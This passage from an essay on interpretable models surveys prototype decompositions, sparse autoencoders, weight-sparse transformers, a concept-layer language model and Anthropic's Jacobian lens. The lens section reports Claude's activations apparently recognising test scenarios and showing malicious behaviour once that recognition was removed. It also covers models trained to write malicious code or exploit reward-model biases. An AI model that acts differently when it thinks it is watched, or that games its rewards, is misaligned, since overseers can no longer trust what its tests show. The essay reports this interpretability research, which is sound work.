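| VGG-19 | 49.7% | 46.8% | 56.9% | 58.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 65.2% | 63.1% | 82.8% | 66.1% |
| DenseNet-161 | 60.0% | 62.2% | 80.7% | 67.5% |

The post-hoc parts are more consistent on four of the five backbones and more stable on four, with no loss of accuracy, so training a network around prototypes is not necessary to get prototypes of this quality. But Tan and colleagues compared their method with only the base version of Huang and colleagues' modified ProtoPNet. On ResNet-34, the full version is more consistent than the post-hoc parts, though less stable.

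The post-hoc scores use three parts per species, usually the head, belly and wing. With ten parts, the method also finds smaller ones such as the throat and tail. Changing the number of parts requires only a new decomposition, whereas ProtoPNet would need retraining. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't recover a part if the network has no distinct features for it.

### How sparse autoencoders work

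A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks down a network's features without starting from any class. A single number in a feature vector often responds to several unrelated things, such as dog noses and car wheels. One explanation is that the network represents more concepts than the vector has numbers by giving each concept its own direction in the feature space. An SAE is meant to recover these directions.

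Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, describe PatchSAE, which they trained on a CLIP vision transformer. Its encoder turns a token **z** of 768 numbers into 49,152 feature activations, **h** = ReLU(**W**_Eᵀ**z**), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A decoder rebuilds the token as **ẑ** = **W**_Dᵀ**h**. Leaving out constant terms, training minimises

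‖**ẑ** − **z**‖² + *λ*‖**h**‖₁

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. The decoder's weights form the dictionary, with one vector for each feature.

Suppose a dictionary has three vectors: "ear" (1, 0), "fur" (0, 1) and "snout" (0.6, 0.8). The token (1.2, 1.6) equals 2 × "snout", but it also equals 1.2 × "ear" + 1.6 × "fur". Both descriptions are exact, but the activations sum to 2 in the first and 2.8 in the second, so the penalty is lower for "snout" alone.

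Other SAEs set the sparsity directly. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps only the *K* largest activations. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that SAEs and NMF solve versions of the same problem, approximating a matrix of features as amounts multiplied by a dictionary. NMF allows no negative numbers, while an SAE limits how many dictionary entries each token can use and trains a network to compute the amounts. At the same sparsity, SAEs reconstructed the features of four large vision models more accurately than the NMF variants tested.

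### Whether the features are parts

Some SAE features clearly correspond to parts. The archetypal SAE that Fel, Lubana and colleagues applied to DINOv2 has separate features for rabbits' ears, faces and paws. It also has one for shadows beneath dogs and one that is active on barbers but not on their clients.

The most detailed study of DINOv2's features, *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found many that are not parts. The researchers trained a dictionary of 32,000 concepts on DINOv2-Base, with eight active per token, and measured how much each concept contributed to linear classifiers for different tasks. The most important concepts for ImageNet classes included objects and parts, but usually also an "Elsewhere" concept, which is active on patches away from the object, but only when the object is present. The 50 most important concepts for segmentation all followed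 outlines or boundaries. Other concepts encoded a patch's position, and hundreds that were active only on register tokens encoded properties such as lighting and motion blur.

A dictionary also doesn't show how its parts form a whole. If the parts of each kind of object formed a distinct group, their concepts might tend to be active together. Fel, Wang and colleagues found no clear clusters of concepts that were active together.

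The outlines of recovered parts can be imprecise even when the parts are real. *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery* (Rawlekar and Gupta, 2026) reports that, among more than 26,000 patches on objects, those crossing a boundary between parts were harder to assign to either part. The paper's method first divides the image along visible edges, then groups the regions by their average DINO features. It beat other training-free methods on four part-discovery benchmarks.

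The images that activate a feature most strongly are weak evidence of its meaning, and the usual numerical measures may be little better. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to human-labelled attributes. They allowed several features per attribute, because an SAE may split "striped belly" into a stripe feature and a belly feature. They then tested the matches on pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute. If a bird's belly changes from solid to striped, the "striped" features should switch on and the "solid" features should switch off.

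In SAEs trained on CLIP and DINOv2, larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less correctly to the changes. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. Of the measures they checked, only the two they proposed themselves reliably distinguished trained SAEs from ones with random weights.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, reached a similar conclusion with a different test. They gave a language model captions of image patches and a feature's activations, and asked it what the feature represents. A language model then used that description to predict the feature's activations on other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, and they checked it in a user study. Established measures of SAE quality did not correlate with this score or with one another.

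### Whether retraining gives the same dictionary

If the features belong to the network, training a second SAE on the same data should recover them. Fel, Lubana and colleagues tested this by training each method four times on DINOv2 with different random seeds. Their stability score is the average cosine similarity between the entries of two dictionaries, paired to make that average as high as possible. The table also gives *R*², the share of the variation in the original features that the reconstruction accounts for.

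| Method | *R*² | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| SAE with a penalty on the sum | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |

The TopK SAE reconstructs the features well, but its dictionary depends heavily on the random seed. In one example, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no close counterpart in another. Fel, Lubana and colleagues suggest that an average similarity near 0.5 between paired concepts from two runs roughly means that half the concepts remain and half are new. It could also mean that most concepts reappear in altered form, since two pairs with similarities of 0.98 and 0.10 have the same average as two pairs at 0.54.

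The archetypal SAE fixes much of this by building its dictionary from real features. Clustering first reduces DINOv2's feature vectors to 32,000 typical ones. Each dictionary entry must be a weighted average of these, such as 70% of one and 30% of another. The relaxed version also allows a small correction, which lets it reconstruct the features almost as well as the TopK SAE.

Some of the agreement between runs may come from the method rather than the network. In the published pseudocode, each dictionary entry starts as one of the typical vectors, so runs that use the same typical vectors start from the same dictionary. Even a dictionary that stays the same across runs could be wrong.

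A test with known answers gives better evidence. Fel, Lubana and colleagues made collages of four objects, such as different gems, and checked whether each kind of object had its own feature. With DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE reached 94% accuracy and the TopK SAE reached 81%. But finding whole objects in simple collages is easier than finding parts in photographs.

### Replacing the original activations

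An SAE describes a network fully only if the rest of the network works as well with the reconstruction as with the original activations. Lim and colleagues replaced the output of the eleventh of CLIP's 12 layers with PatchSAE's reconstruction. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, whose labels it was not trained on, fell from 68.25% to 64.82%. Accuracy was 0.1% with every SAE feature switched off.

The loss of 3.4 points is larger than DisParQ's on ImageNet or ProtoQuant's on ViT-B/16. However, both methods train a new classifier, while CLIP's last layer processed the reconstruction without any adjustment. With a newly trained probe, the best SAE in Pardyl and colleagues' tests lost almost nothing.

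*R*² can't replace this kind of test. The dictionary in *Into the Rabbit Hull* accounts for more than 88% of the variation in DINOv2's features, but the remaining variation could still matter for classification. Tan and colleagues' residual shows how much accuracy can depend on what a set of parts leaves out.

### Testing causes

To show that a network recognised a bird by its beak, researchers need evidence that the recovered feature depends on the beak and that the prediction depends on the feature. They can test the first by changing the beak in the image, and the second by changing only the feature.

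The location where a feature is active is not enough to show what it represents, because attention mixes information from across the image. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) traced features in CLIP back to the patches that caused them to activate. These were often not the patches where the features were active. One feature seemed to represent an open mouth, but its activation also depended on eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" was a better description. Inserting the patches they had identified as causes into images controlled the features better than inserting the patches with the highest activations.

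"Elsewhere" concepts are a more extreme case. One such concept activates on the grass around a rabbit, but masking the rabbit makes the concept disappear, so it depends on the rabbit. A heatmap alone would wrongly suggest that DINOv2 identifies the rabbit by the grass.

Lim and colleagues tested the second half by switching off PatchSAE features. Removing the features most often active for each class reduced accuracy sharply, while removing the same number at random had little effect until many were removed. The frequently active features therefore affect CLIP's predictions. But the experiment tested features in groups, and it doesn't show whether a feature labelled "dog's nose" affects predictions because it responds to noses.

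Tan and colleagues give one example of editing a single part. A network misclassified an oboe as an object whose three parts seemed to represent the background, a long thin pipe and a trigger. Setting the pipe's contribution to zero corrected the prediction. This fits the idea that the oboe's shape had misled the network, but removing any large contribution to the wrong class could also have corrected it. A better test would compare removing the pipe with removing other parts that contribute equally, across many images.

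Newer work tries to show what an edit changes. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats SAE explanations as hypotheses to test. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) describes a method that finds the patch features supporting a feature of the class token, edits the patches in that direction and converts the result back into an image. A person can then see whether strengthening a supposed beak feature produces a larger beak. However, the network that generates the image could add details of its own.

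Some post-hoc explanations don't claim to describe what caused a prediction. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) explains a bee's classification with expert-written rules based on traits such as a green head and thorax, pollen on the hind legs and no fuzzy body. Separately trained predictors estimate which of these traits are present. Mirhaji and colleagues state that the chosen rule does not reconstruct the classifier's internal decision process. The rule can teach someone to recognise the bee, but changing it wouldn't change the classifier's prediction.

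An exact decomposition like Tan and colleagues' automatically satisfies the second half of the test at the last layer. In the bird example, deleting the refined head part lowers the class score by exactly 2.75. But painting over the head in the photograph could lower the score by a different amount, because the backbone may also use the head to compute the features at the wing. Hesse and colleagues' artificial birds would be good for measuring this difference, because they can lack a beak or wing and still resemble the network's training images.

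## Designed structure and post-hoc analysis in frontier language models

Developers of language models can also design a network that people can understand, or train an unconstrained one and analyse it afterwards. So far, language models with designed structure are far less capable than the most capable language models, known as frontier models. Anthropic analyses its own frontier models, called Claude, after training.

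### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that decisions such as whether to grant parole should use interpretable models. She thinks researchers often assume, without trying to build one, that such a model would be less accurate. As an example, she cites a graph from DARPA, a US military research agency, in which accuracy falls smoothly as models become easier to explain. The graph was not based on data and had no units on its axes.

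Most of her evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something to people. In criminal justice, she compares COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US bail and parole decisions, with a machine-learned list of three rules about age, sex and past offences. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but the two had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. A longer form is also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks enter each of 130 factors wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms will have at least one error.

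Rudin reports similar results for electrical failures in New York City and for credit scoring. In the New York project, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Being able to interpret the results helped her team correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly.

She also gives a general reason to expect that accurate interpretable models exist. A limited dataset often allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and she calls this group of models a Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model that people can interpret.

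She objects to post-hoc explanation because it usually means building a second model to imitate the first. If the second model agrees with the first 90% of the time, its explanation is wrong 10% of the time. Even if it matched every output, it could rely on different inputs. For example, it might use race to reproduce the predictions of a model that uses only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

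Evidence from court records and credit files may not apply to photographs or text, where a network has to learn its own features. Rudin limits her strongest claim to structured data. For vision, she says that some forms of interpretability need not reduce accuracy. She describes ProtoPNet as about as accurate as the networks it was built from, although Tan and colleagues' newer baselines are more accurate.

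The Rashomon argument gives a reason to think an accurate interpretable model exists, but not a way to find it. Rudin acknowledges that the search can require a lot of computation and expertise. She also accepts that some applications might need a black box, although she had not come across one that did.

Rudin's objection to imitation applies less to methods that analyse the network itself, such as Tan and colleagues' decomposition of class scores. Interpretable models can also have hidden faults. ProtoPNet's explanations did not expose its reliance on compression artefacts, although Rudin argues that an interpretable model would have exposed an X-ray classifier's reliance on the word "portable" in the image.

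*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) treats handwriting recognition and online image classification as low-stakes tasks, and calls for interpretable models only for high-stakes decisions. This distinction is hard to apply to a general-purpose language model, because people can use the same model to plan a party and to interpret a medical report.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tested the trade-off directly in language models (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections.

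Training starts with a dense network, in which almost every weight is nonzero. After each update, the procedure keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps usually shrinks over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A milder constraint allows only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero.

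Gao and colleagues measured interpretability with 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, an algorithm searches for the smallest circuit, a set of neurons and other channels joined by nonzero weights, that can do the task when all activations outside it are replaced with their average values. The circuit must reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

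Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well overall. Removing a circuit from the network severely harmed performance on that circuit's task, which is good evidence that the network relies on it.

One circuit, with only nine connections, determines whether quoted text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron responds to both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the quoted text.

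Understanding a circuit also let the researchers predict mistakes. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, another circuit marks each opening bracket and averages the marks over all the tokens so far. Two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 that one bracket gives among 10. The researchers therefore expected the model to fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so researchers can learn something about dense models by studying a sparse one.

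Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics processors multiply full matrices quickly but can't efficiently skip scattered zeros, so the hardware argument is stronger here than it was for capsule networks. Many neurons also die during training, as capsules did.

For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the network wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improved both. However, Gao and colleagues have not found a way to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider it infeasible to train an interpretable frontier model this way.

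Small circuits can still be hard to understand. The team interpreted only three by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so the circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives further evidence that sparsity helps, reporting that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

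Gao and colleagues also propose a way to study existing dense models by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps called bridges that translate activations between the two at every stage. They train the pair to produce the dense model's output even when one network computes the early layers and the other computes the rest. In one test, they changed the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing double-quoted text with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A second test, on the ends of lines of code, had a weaker effect. Both tests used hand-picked channels and a dense model with only four layers.

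### A language model with a concept layer

The AI company Guide Labs added structure only near the end of its network. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced the model, which has eight billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. The company's *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes how the model works and the trade-offs of its concept layer.

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens and can predict several at once. Just before the output, a concept layer splits the transformer's vector **h** into three parts:

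**h** = **k** + **u** + **ε**

Here **k** is a weighted sum of vectors for known concepts, which had labels during training, and **u** is a weighted sum of vectors for concepts the model learned without labels. The residual **ε** is whatever **k** and **u** leave out. The last layer is linear, so the score of a token with output weights **w** is **k**·**w** + **u**·**w** + **ε**·**w**. If these terms are 3.0, 1.2 and 0.4 for the token "loan", its score is 4.6. The 3.0 can be divided further by concept, for example into 2.5 from "finance" and 0.5 from "housing".

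No suitable list of concepts existed, so Guide Labs extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. It then trained a separate network to label the training text. The final model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts for each token.

The table compares Steerling-8B with open models of similar size. MMLU tests general knowledge and GSM8K tests school mathematics. The last column averages these and five other benchmarks.

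| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4% | 44.4% | 51.6% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 45.9% | 13.1% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2% | 17.4% | 49.3% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 65.4% | 48.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3% | 46.4% | 60.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9% | 70.3% | 61.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7% | 67.5% | 67.3% |

Steerling-8B scores 6.2 points below the average of the other six models and 10.2 points below LLaDA, which is also a diffusion model. Guide Labs points out that the others used roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute, so the table can't show how much of the gap, if any, comes from the concept layer.

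A better comparison comes from smaller models trained on the same data with and without the layer. For conventional models that predict one token at a time, each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by about 13% without the layer and 15% with it. Guide Labs concludes that the layer imposes a small penalty that does not change with scale.

These rates may not be reliable evidence that larger models with the concept layer would eventually overtake ordinary ones, because Guide Labs attributes the faster improvement partly to a handicap in its smallest models, where the layer takes up most of the parameters. Steerling-8B also used about 760 times as much compute as the largest models without the layer in this comparison, so any estimate of how much performance is lost by adding the layer at that size is an extrapolation.

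The exact sum is weaker evidence than it seems because **ε** is defined as the remainder. The three parts would add up to **h** even if the concepts were meaningless, as with Tan and colleagues' refined parts. Randomly dropping **ε** during training discourages the model from relying on it. In the final model, known and unknown concepts together account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to the scores. That figure combines concepts that people named in advance with those that still need interpretation. Guide Labs tried removing **ε** but kept it because the model performed worse without it.

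The design alone did not provide control either. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts Guide Labs tested never became active, even when it added their vectors to the network's activations. Extra training improved this. On a scale from 0 to 2, the resulting text scored 1.25 for expressing the chosen concept and 1.06 for quality. The combined score was 1.15, about the same as the 1.16 that the earlier version reached when the prompt only named and described the concept.

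A forum post titled *Steerling-8B* objects that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts don't affect its decisions. The concept terms contribute directly to the token scores, which answers part of the objection. But the post is right that matching the labels well doesn't show what information the transformer used to reach its decision.

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes finding the concepts behind a harmful output, such as instructions for making explosives, and suppressing them while the model runs. Plant and Guo's *Introducing Clarity* (June 2026) announced an invitation-only platform that uses a version of Steerling-8B trained to follow instructions.

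### Reading Claude's unspoken words

Anthropic's analysis starts with an existing model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which turns an activation inside a model into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to produce, now or later.

For each layer, they measure how a small change in the activation **h** affects the model's final vectors. They average this effect over many positions in 1,000 prompts to get a matrix **J**. The lens then computes

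word probabilities = softmax(**W** norm(**Jh**))

where norm rescales the vector and **W** is the matrix the model already uses to turn its final vector into word scores.

If an activation is (2, 1) and **J** swaps the two numbers, the result is (1, 2). With output weights of (0, 1) for "fake" and (1, 0) for "tree", the scores are 2 and 1, ignoring the rescaling. If these are the only two words, "fake" gets a probability of 73%. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out **J** and would give "tree" 73% instead. **J** corrects for differences in how earlier and later layers represent the same concept.

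In tests of Claude's behaviour, the lens returned words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" even when nothing similar appeared in the output. It sometimes returned "fake" or "fictional", which suggests that the activations encoded that the scenario was a test. When Gurnee and colleagues removed these representations, Claude showed malicious behaviour that tests of its normal outputs alone would have missed.

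The lens also gave relevant words for two models that researchers trained to misbehave. It returned "secretly" and "trick" for a model disposed to write malicious code, and "reward" and "bias" for one trained to exploit biases in the models that score outputs during training. These faults were deliberate, so the results don't show how often the lens would reveal a fault that nobody suspected.

The basic version of the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. Most of the model's features also lie outside the J-space, the set of activations that a few of the lens's word vectors can describe. Anthropic reports that Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts when researchers blocked the J-space, although it lost more complex abilities. Lens output with no suspicious words is therefore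 weak evidence that a model is safe.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers published a method that traces how a model's features affect one another. Gao and colleagues note that the method finds circuits for many behaviours in deployed models but doesn't fully explain the models' attention patterns.

### How far the vision results apply

A person can check a "beak" concept against the beak in a photograph, but many things that matter in a language model, such as an intention to mislead, have no visible form to check against. Guide Labs says its labelled concepts mostly describe the topics of the training documents. A "finance" concept might show that an answer is about investments, but not whether the advice serves the reader or the seller.

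An image classifier also chooses from a fixed list of labels, whereas a language model can write long answers or carry out tasks with many steps. Steerling-8B uses up to 160 concepts per token, so a 1,000-token answer could involve 160,000 contributions. Small losses in accuracy can build up over many steps. If every step must succeed and errors are independent, a model that is 99% accurate at each step completes a 50-step task 61% of the time, while one that is 98% accurate completes it 36% of the time. A similar constraint could therefore reduce a language model's success on long tasks by more than the one-point gap on ImageNet suggests.

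Steerling-8B's concept layer leaves the transformer's earlier computation unexplained, just as ProtoQuant and DisParQ leave their borrowed backbones unexplained. The biggest difference is that this computation turns pixels into features in a bird classifier, but could include planning in a language model. Gurnee and colleagues found that abstract concepts appear in Claude's middle layers and are replaced near the end by representations of the words it is about to produce. If Steerling-8B works similarly, its concept layer may come too late to reveal a plan.

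Weight sparsity avoids this problem because it applies to the whole network, but it takes far more compute. Similarly, among the vision models, readable heads on pretrained backbones lost much less accuracy than capsule and GLOM-style networks.

### Combining design and analysis

The best argument for designed structure is that people know in advance which concepts the model will use and can see their exact contribution to each output. Post-hoc dictionaries are less dependable, since retraining a sparse autoencoder can produce a different set of features. A concept layer also adds relatively less overhead as models grow, and in Steerling-8B it accounts for only about 4% of the parameters. The argument is strongest for narrow, high-stakes decisions that depend on a few known factors, which are the decisions Rudin's evidence covers.

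Post-hoc analysis works on the models people use and doesn't make them less capable. It can also examine the middle layers, where Gurnee and colleagues found signs that Claude's activations distinguished tests from real situations. Developers can repeat the analysis when a better method appears, without training a new model.

Designed structure and post-hoc analysis are already used together. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes interpreting the model's unlabelled concepts after training. These concepts include British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. The design does not explain the layers before Steerling-8B's concept layer, but researchers could similarly apply the Jacobian lens to them.

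Gao and colleagues suggest using bridges to study a frontier model on a narrow but important set of tasks, such as those involving deception. This would take much less compute than building a sparse version of the whole model. They also want to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to look for mechanisms that larger dense models might share. The bracket-counting error shows how this could work, but complex behaviour may not have such a simple explanation.

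Post-hoc findings can also guide training. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and words such as "honest" appeared in the lens's output. Removing the new representations of these words reversed most of the improvement, which is evidence that the representations helped cause the better behaviour.

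Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could ban black boxes wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. This rule would have little effect on frontier language models today, because neither weight-sparse transformers nor Steerling-8B comes close to matching them. Her weaker proposal, requiring companies to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are, would be more useful for these models. A developer could train two large models with the same data and compute, one with a concept layer and one without, then plant the same hidden fault in both. Comparing the models' abilities, and how often independent auditors find the fault in each, would show how much the concept layer reduces performance and how much it helps auditors.
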